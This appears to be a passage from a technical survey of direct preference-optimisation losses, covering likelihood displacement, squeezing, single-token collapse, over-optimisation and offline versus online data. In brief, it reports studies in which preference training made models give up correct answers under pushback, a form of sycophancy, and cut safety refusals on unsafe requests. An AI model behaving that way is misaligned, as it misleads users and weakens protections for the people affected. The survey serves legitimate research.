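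Liao and colleagues justify adapting only $\gamma$ by arguing that $\beta$ doesn't affect the solution training converges to. But $\beta$ also appears inside the logistic function in their condition for a solution, so changing it moves the solution too. $\beta$ also has a large role in Fan and colleagues' analysis. RMiPO still fixes three numbers ($\beta$ at 2 and the two limits on the margin), and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it removes the need for tuning without reducing the number of settings.

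RMiPO's length-controlled win rates were 0.8 to 6.0 points higher than SimPO's on four models. Training with RMiPO took 6.75 hours, compared with 6.17 for SimPO and nearly 8 for DPO. The SimPO scores are identical to those Meng and colleagues published in 2024, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gain.

RMiPO also scored within 0.6 points of SimPER on every model. SimPER is an earlier loss that maximises $p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - p_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ and has no settings. Its reported results vary between papers, however. On Mistral 7B Instruct, Liao and colleagues report a win rate of 37.8%, while Fan and colleagues obtained 24.3% when they trained it with the same learning rate as ξ-DPO.

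## Why training can make the preferred answer less likely (2024–2026)

Most pairwise losses depend only on the gap between two scores, so they can fall while both answers become less likely. In the worked pair from the DPO derivation, training moved the chosen answer's log-probability from −52 to −50 and the rejected answer's from −30 to −31. Suppose training had moved them to −54 and −35 instead. The log-ratios would be −2 and −5, so the gap would still be 3 and DPO's loss would still be 0.554, but the chosen answer would be 55 times less likely than in the original example.

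Probabilities sum to 1, so the lost probability must go to other answers. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt each have a probability of 40%, and all other answers share 20%. One policy changes these figures to 50%, 5% and 45%, and another to 10%, 1% and 89%. Both make the chosen answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, so DPO gives them the same loss, regardless of which other answers gain probability.

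The DPO gradient pushes the chosen answer's likelihood up, so any fall must come from side effects. In an experiment with 64 prompts, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair raised the likelihood of the chosen answer and similar answers. When the model trained on many pairs together, updates from some pairs interfered with others, which could lower the chosen answer's likelihood. Other researchers have traced the fall to the pairs themselves or to the way a model computes probabilities.

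### Nearly identical answers

Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper *Smaug* attributed the drop in the preferred answer's probability to pairs whose answers differ very little, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem with one digit changed. The problem arises in the text after the difference. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training that raises the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ pushes its logit up with strength $1-p$, and training that lowers it pushes the logit down just as strongly.

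Suppose the word after the digit has a probability of 0.9 when the digit is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. DPO pushes the word's logit up by 0.1 in the chosen answer and down by 0.2 in the rejected one. If the two contexts are so similar that the model processes them almost identically, the net effect is to lower the logit in both answers. When the answers share a long ending, this happens at every token of that ending.

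Their remedy, DPO-Positive, reduces the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_\theta(x,y_w))\big)\Big)\Big]$$

With $\lambda$ at 5 and log-ratios of −2 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one, the penalty is 10, so the margin drops from 0.3 to −0.7. The loss then pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up six times as hard as it pushes the rejected answer's down.

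Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested whether edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, predicts when the preferred answer becomes less likely. They trained models on groups of UltraFeedback pairs with different edit distances, and the preferred answers became more likely in almost every group. However, UltraFeedback's answers come from different models and probably rarely differ by a single word, so this is weak evidence about the pairs that Pal and colleagues described.

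### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" when the chosen answers' average log-probability falls while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment asked models whether they agreed with a statement, with one token as the answer. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten runs:

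| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |

These answers have no shared ending and there is only one training pair, so neither a shared ending nor other training pairs can be the cause. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the effect to the vectors inside the model. The network summarises the text so far as a vector, called the hidden state, and each token also has a vector. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state. Leaving aside changes to the token vectors, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

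An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can favour the opposite answer. Let No be (1, 1), Never (1.5, −0.5) and Yes (−1, 1), where the first number represents negativity. Subtracting Never from No gives (−0.5, 1.5), so the negative meaning they share cancels out. A step in that direction raises the logit of No by 1 and that of Yes by 2, and lowers that of Never by 1.5. If the probabilities start at 50% for No, 40% for Yes and 10% for Never, No falls to 31% and Yes rises to 68%, even though No becomes much more likely relative to Never.

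For longer answers, the analysis leads to a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen answers' log-probability rose in the lowest-scoring sets and fell further as the score increased in the others.

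They then examined a case where displacement could do harm. They took Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained to follow instructions, and sampled two answers to each unsafe request in a set. A judge model labelled each answer a refusal or a non-refusal. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to rank two answers of the same type. DPO on these pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

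In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the data mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring No to Never. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two non-refusals, the refusal rate also fell. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better, raising the refusal rate.

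That filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers were of the same type. Discarding all such pairs might bring much of the same benefit, at least when developers can label the answers this clearly. But the experiment shows that training on accurate labels can produce the opposite of the intended behaviour.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus on the push against the rejected answer. When a training step of size 1 lowers a token's log-probability, its logit falls by 1 minus its probability, and every other token's logit rises by that token's own probability. The most likely token therefore gets the largest boost. The effect depends heavily on how likely the rejected token was to begin with:

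| Probability before | After pushing down the 1% token | After pushing down the 70% token |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down the unlikely token lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but the leading token gains ten points, mostly from the other two tokens. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It matters for fixed datasets because answers written by people or other models are often unlikely under the policy. If the chosen answer's next token isn't the leading one, that token can lose probability too.

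Squeezing can't explain the experiment with No and Never. When both answers continue the same text, the upward push on the chosen token exactly cancels the side effects on all other logits. This cancellation no longer happens in longer answers, because the text before each token differs between the two answers. Squeezing therefore complements Razin and colleagues' account.

To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of many kinds of answer, including rephrasings, replies to other prompts and random sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO. They also tracked the policy's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so probability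 was concentrating on tokens that were already the most likely. They suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

Their counterintuitive remedy is to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO starts. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with a model trained in the usual way. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%.

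Later work has examined the cause in more detail. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions where the loss has high curvature, and proposes an optimiser that favours flatter regions. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses. Its penalty, N-DPO, kept the chosen answers' likelihood roughly constant during DPO training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method, and derives a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

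### Losses that constrain more than the gap

Several losses restrict the two answers' likelihoods separately. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add a target for each log-ratio:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cal\text{-}DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\rho_w - \rho_l) + \Big(\rho_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\rho_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. When $\beta = 0.1$, their targets are +5 and −5. IPO also has a numerical target, but only for the gap between them.

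D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the chosen answer shouldn't always become more likely. "Chosen" means only that an answer was better than its rival, and a strong model may already write better ones. They estimate that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen answers. Anchored preference optimisation (APO) therefore has two versions, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward:

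$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

APO-zero is for chosen answers that are better than the model's own. It makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. APO-down is for chosen answers that are worse than the model's own. It makes both answers less likely, but reduces the likelihood of the rejected one more.

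The worked pair shows how the losses differ. DPO can't distinguish the version in which the chosen answer gained probability from the one in which it lost some:

| Loss (β = 0.1) | Log-ratios +2 and −1 | Log-ratios −2 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| DPO-Positive (λ = 5) | 0.554 | 1.103 |
| Cal-DPO | 25.05 | 49.05 |
| APO-zero | −0.075 | −0.073 |
| APO-down | −0.025 | −0.124 |

Cal-DPO's squared terms account for almost all of its loss, so at this beta it mainly fits the two targets. APO-zero barely distinguishes the two cases, because the logistic function is nearly straight around zero. Like DPO, it pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, but sets no target level for either. Unlike DPO's, its push against the rejected answer fades as that answer becomes unlikely, even if the gap between the two answers is still small.

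Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. The chosen answers' implicit reward fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive under Cal-DPO. On GSM8K, DPO lowered the score from 28.1% to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. Training with SLiC's hinge loss gave 33.7%, even though that loss constrains only the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Displacement therefore can't be the whole reason for DPO's poor result.

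They also compared the methods on the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 judged each method's answers against the chosen answers in the data. Cal-DPO won 59.4% of comparisons on summaries and 64.6% on dialogues, compared with 57.6% and 59.4% for DPO and 58.8% and 57.9% for DPO-Positive. DPO with an SFT term did worse than plain DPO on both tasks, so raising the chosen answer's likelihood doesn't reliably improve answers.

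D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. They measured the best of 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. For one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo made small improvements to the model's own answers. Training on this dataset with APO-zero raised the score by 7.65 points, compared with 0.55 for DPO, but on a later version of the test the gains were 5.95 and 5.05. With UltraFeedback's existing answers, APO-down gained the most, as predicted, at 2.70 points, compared with 1.10 for DPO and 0.80 for APO-zero.

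The revised answers were closer to their originals than the paired answers in any other dataset, yet they produced the best result. This complicates Razin and colleagues' advice to choose distinct pairs. A model can learn precisely what to improve from small differences, provided the loss doesn't also make the good answer less likely. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses APO-zero instead of DPO to avoid this problem, because its pairs differ by as little as a noun phrase.

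Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, do without a reference model. Their loss adds an SFT term on the chosen answer to two others:

$$\lambda_l\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - \delta)^{p}\big] \;+\; \lambda_d \max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)$$

The first of these terms discourages very low probabilities for the rejected answer's tokens. Its penalty uses softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large ones. With the paper's settings ($\delta$ = 1.25, $p$ = 2.5), the penalty before weighting is 0.04 for a token with a probability of 90%, 0.4 at 29% and 28 at 0.7%. The second term widens the gap $\Delta$ in average log-probability and becomes zero once $\Delta$ reaches $m_h$ = 1.5. SLIME therefore supports the chosen answer, keeps the rejected one from becoming too unlikely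 and limits the gap that the loss rewards.

SLIME outscored DPO and SimPO in five of six benchmark comparisons on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Removing SLIME's SFT term hurt performance most, lowering one model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.15 to 5.21. Afanasyev and Iov infer from benchmark scores that SimPO "unlearns" good answers, but they don't track the answers' likelihoods. SLIME has seven settings to tune.

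Another approach changes the KL penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties that apply a function $f$ to the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. It proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if $f$ is lowest at a ratio of 1 or more, though there is no proof that this condition is sufficient. The KL divergence fails this condition because it uses $f(t) = t \log t$, which is lowest at about 0.37. The proposed alternative, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, though most of the tests used a single model and dataset.

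### Collapse onto a single token

In October 2026, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues described a more extreme failure in *ECHO*. They trained Llama 2 7B to rank four responses to each of 5,383 driving situations. Like SimPO, their loss compared average log-probabilities per token, but it used whole lists and had no target margin. On new lists, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. Yet almost every text it produced degenerated into repetitions of "textt", a token it had hardly ever used before.

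Li and colleagues traced this to the hidden states, which training had shifted in roughly the same direction regardless of the prompt, the position or the quality of the answer. In four collapsing runs, this common offset lowered both answers' log-probabilities by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by at most 2.7, so the loss did little to limit it. Eventually the offset raised one token's logit above those of all sensible candidates.

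Their interventions strongly suggest that the offset caused the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. The squeezing effect predicts that already likely tokens will gain probability, but the tokens that took over here had typically started 17 to 39 points of log-probability below the most likely token.

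Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in this way within six times the normal training budget. Whether it happens with other losses depends largely on how wide a gap they demand. Li and colleagues measure this as the gap per token at which the training signal has fallen to about 1% of its starting strength:

| Loss and starting point | Gap demanded per token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, base model | 42 | Collapse at the normal budget, with or without a reference model |
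| SimPO, base model | 2.4 | No single-token collapse at the normal budget, but poor text; collapse at three times the budget when all parameters were trained |
| SimPO, after SFT | 3.0 | No collapse at three times the budget, but worse answers |
| DPO, base model | 0.3 | No collapse at three times the budget |

DPO sums log-ratios over the whole answer, so each token's log-ratio needs to change only slightly. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't prevent collapse, so DPO's reference model isn't what protects it. The risk of collapse is therefore greatest for losses that average over tokens and use a small beta. Most of the comparison started from base models without SFT, and most settings were run only once, so the results are weaker evidence about the usual sequence of SFT followed by a short preference stage.

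Constraining likelihoods only partly helped. On Llama 2, at three times the normal budget, DPO-Positive, N-DPO and an SFT term each left 71% to 81% of the displaced probability on one rare token. Li and colleagues' remedy keeps the offset out of the loss and penalises it separately. This reduced that share to 20% or less, but 6% to 12% of the samples were still degenerate, compared with 2% for the SFT term alone.

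### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Answers can also deteriorate long before a model collapses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning, using a second reward model in place of human judges. A simple formula described how true quality rose and then fell:

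$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

Direct losses have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of beta for each. GPT-4 judged the results against the dataset's summaries. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, the best model often appeared after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. The formula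 from reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the fit isn't specific evidence for that formula.

They attribute the decline to the data covering too few of the possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset prefers A to B once and B to A once. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A and B could each have a probability of 50%, or they could each have almost none, with the rest on C, which nobody has judged.

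The usual training metrics were a poor guide to answer quality. Within each model size, accuracy at ordering preference pairs had no clear relation to win rate. In *ECHO*, across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to write answers that a separate reward model scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

### When a falling likelihood is harmless

Rafailov and colleagues also argue that a fall in the chosen answers' likelihood is to be expected. Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers first, so the reference model roughly matches their distribution. The average log-ratio of those answers is then approximately

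$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This is zero at the start of training and can only fall as the policy changes, whether the policy gets better or worse. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as the chosen summaries became less likely, then declined. They conclude that likelihoods must fall for the policy to improve. That goes too far, because Cal-DPO raised the chosen answers' likelihood on the same summarisation data and still had a higher win rate than DPO.

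Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record and a prompt has many acceptable answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that mathematics and reasoning are different because only a few answers are correct. Displacement can also harm refusals if most training pairs compare one refusal with another.

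Training can also go wrong when the chosen answers become more likely. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on the driving lists, the chosen answers' log-probability rose by 0.62 per token, but 11 of the 12 saved samples consisted mostly of variations on the word "crash".

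## Where the answer pairs come from: fixed datasets and fresh samples (2024–2026)

When training makes the chosen answers less likely, the lost probability can go to answers that nobody has compared. How much this matters depends on where the pairs came from. In offline training, the pairs exist before training starts, often with answers written by people or other models. In online (or on-policy) training, the policy writes the answers itself, and a judge compares them during training.

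### What a fixed dataset leaves open

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example with three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 50% each and never gives C. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, and it is lowest when B's probability is zero. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore fits the data perfectly, however bad C is. Reinforcement learning can't reach this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

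A real model gives every answer some probability, and DPO's derivation assumes this. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 1% and splits the rest evenly between A and B. DPO's loss still doesn't constrain C's probability. With beta at 0.1, reinforcement learning would make C nine times as likely as A only if the reward model scored C 0.61 points higher. The reward model wasn't trained on C either, so it could make that mistake, but because of the KL penalty, a smaller one wouldn't make C that likely.

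The example shows an outcome that the loss permits, but training does not always produce it. If each answer had its own logit, gradient descent on this pair would make C less likely. C can become more likely only if the answers share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23%, even though that answer was missing from the data. The reward model also scored some missing answers too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept them unlikely.

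### DPO against PPO in 2024

At the time, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on safety, dialogue and programming. For safety, they started from a Llama 2 7B model that had learned from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and trained it on SafeRLHF, a set of over 30,000 comparisons. The table gives the share of safe answers and a helpfulness score relative to a model released with the dataset:

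| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO with four rounds of fresh answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

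DPO improved greatly when the model had first been trained on similar answers, which supports the view that unfamiliar data was the problem. With fresh answers, DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful than PPO.

In dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. The widest gap was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of them after SFT and 22.4% after PPO, but after DPO it solved none and wrote meaningless code. Training with DPO on freshly sampled programs, labelled using test cases, raised the score to only 3.2%. The drop to zero looks more like a collapse in training than a fair measure of what DPO can do.

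PPO also needed careful tuning. On APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version cut the model's score on the easiest problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages (how far each answer's reward exceeds the expected reward), using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the score to 44.4%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and averaged its results across 11 benchmarks in six categories. When both methods trained on the same comparisons, PPO scored higher than DPO with all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one dataset of votes by Chatbot Arena users, on which training with DPO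 had made the model much less safe.

The choice of data mattered far more. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 for a set of Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 for UltraFeedback, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The best datasets contained synthetic answers that a model had rated separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Ivison and colleagues found that correct rankings mattered more than the quality of the answers.

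Better reward models helped PPO less than expected. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 53% to 58%, but it raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse.

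### Why fresh samples help

PPO and DPO differ in several ways at once, so Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the source of the answers by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement and relabelled the pairs in four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged answers that the policy sampled. Both policies therefore relied on the same preference labels.

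At a given KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally produced better answers, and its highest win rate exceeded that of offline training on all four datasets. Offline training did worse even though it had an advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for it but kept the online settings fixed.

One possible explanation they tested was that online training simply sees more varied answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. On most of the datasets, this barely improved on ordinary offline training, although the same pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run. Shuffling them slightly did no harm. A pair seems to be most useful while the policy is still likely to give the answers in it.

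Offline training hardly improved on SFT even when both answers in each pair came from the finished online policy, which wrote much better answers. This is evidence against another explanation, that the answers in the offline data were too poor. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts.

The offline policies were better at the task they were trained on, ordering 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online policies ordered less than 50% correctly but still wrote better answers. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. All of them were T5 models, which were well behind the best models of 2024.

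### Online and iterative DPO

DPO's loss doesn't require old data, so developers can keep the loss and replace the pairs. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy samples two or more answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a program scores them.
3. A better and a worse answer to the same prompt form a pair.
4. The DPO loss updates the policy on these pairs, and the next round begins.

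Online DPO samples and ranks new answers for every batch. Iterative DPO generates a whole dataset, trains on it and repeats this a few times, often using the latest policy as the new reference model. Both reintroduce sampling and usually a reward model, but neither needs PPO's value function.

Mistral's report on its small open models, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes a version of online DPO. The policy samples two answers at a temperature of 0.7, and a reward model reads both and estimates the probability $p$ that people would prefer the first. Instead of declaring a winner, the loss weights both possible orders:

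$$\mathcal{L} = p\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_1, y_2) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_2, y_1)$$

This has the same form as conservative DPO, but with a separate estimate of uncertainty for each pair. Mistral also marks any answer that repeats itself endlessly as the loser. This fault comes from the policy itself, so an offline dataset would rarely contain it. Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version, but gives no figures.

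Sampling from the policy also creates a feedback loop. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop for IPO. IPO rewards an answer for its average chance of beating answers from the data's source, so changing the source can change which answer wins. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. If the source gives all three equally often, B's average is 63% and A's is 53%, so IPO favours B even though A beats both B and C. If the source gives A and B 48% of the time each and C only 4%, A's average is 53% and B's is 49%, so IPO favours A. Such reversals can't happen when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

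For repeated training, Chen and colleagues study the update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\,g_t(y)/\beta}$$

Here $g_t(y)$ is the average chance that $y$ beats a rival answer when a fraction $\lambda$ of the rival answers comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. (The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) The reference model stays fixed when $\alpha$ is 0, and the latest policy replaces it every round when $\alpha$ is 1.

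If one answer's average chance of winning is always 10 percentage points higher than another's and beta is 0.1, a single round produces a log-ratio gap of 1. If the reference model is replaced every round, the gap grows by 1 each round, and after ten rounds the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's has grown by a factor of about 22,000. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the gap levels off at 2. Chen and colleagues prove that with $\alpha$ at 1 and a consistent ranking, the policy eventually gives only the top answer.

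Preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. If the preferred answer in each pair wins 70% of the time, beta is 0.1, and all comparison answers come from the current policy, the policy keeps oscillating even with a fixed reference model. Drawing half of the comparison answers from a fixed, uniform distribution is enough for the policy to settle if it starts close to an even split.

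Chen and colleagues confirmed both effects in simulations based on human ratings of four answers per prompt, and found similar behaviour for DPO. But the simulations adjusted four probabilities directly, without a language model, and ran for 3,000 rounds. Developers who run only a few rounds may never reach these extremes, but the analysis gives them a reason to keep an old reference model or some offline data.

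### Choosing and building datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five public datasets on 14 benchmarks, keeping DPO and its settings fixed. For a Llama 3.1 8B model that averaged 50.1 after SFT, the average after DPO ranged from 50.2 with pairs of computer programs to 54.0 with TuluDPO, a large general mixture. The datasets also differ greatly in size, so quality isn't the only possible cause.

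A separate reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of the five datasets. Some of these disagreements probably come from the reward model's errors, or from pairs whose answers are about equally good. Djuhera and colleagues nevertheless used the reward model's scores to build a new mixture, UltraMix. They kept pairs if the prompt was clear and not very easy, and if the reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen answer a fairly high score. They also removed duplicates.

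The resulting 170,000 pairs did slightly better than TuluDPO overall but worse at programming and following instructions. The filters had removed too many ordinary requests for information. Djuhera and colleagues therefore added 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts. The final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher on average on all eight models tested. The researchers adjusted the recipe after seeing benchmark results, so the gain on other tasks may be smaller. UltraMix also relies on a reward model, but only once, before training.

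*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a simpler approach, which the Allen Institute for AI used for its open models. For the reasoning model, Qwen3 32B generated every chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B generated every rejected one. This is called delta learning because the useful signal is the difference between the answers. Further SFT on the stronger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the pairs made it better.

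This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues, who found that a large contrast didn't help when both answers were far from what the SFT model would write. One possible explanation is that the chosen answers may have been fairly familiar to Olmo 3, because much of its SFT data came from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model.

The choice of models also matters. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2 1.5B on answer pairs from five combinations of a strong and a weak model. The average gain over seven benchmarks was 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for an existing mixed dataset.

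Delta learning can also teach behaviour that nobody intended. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, then objected to their correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo the change. Yet only 4% of the preference data had more than one turn, and the researchers found no examples in the data of a model wrongly giving in.

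They traced the effect to the models that wrote the pairs. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give an answer. This reward favours anything that C does more often than R, whether or not it is desirable. Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on their pairs produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

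KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and both versions of APO increased the rate at least as much as DPO, so changing the loss doesn't fix the problem. SFT on the chosen answers had less than half the effect. Pairs from a varied pool of models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answer, also raised the rate much less. Training changed the model's behaviour in a whole type of conversation that was almost absent from the data, whereas the DPO example with answer C involved one missing answer.

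### What recent models use

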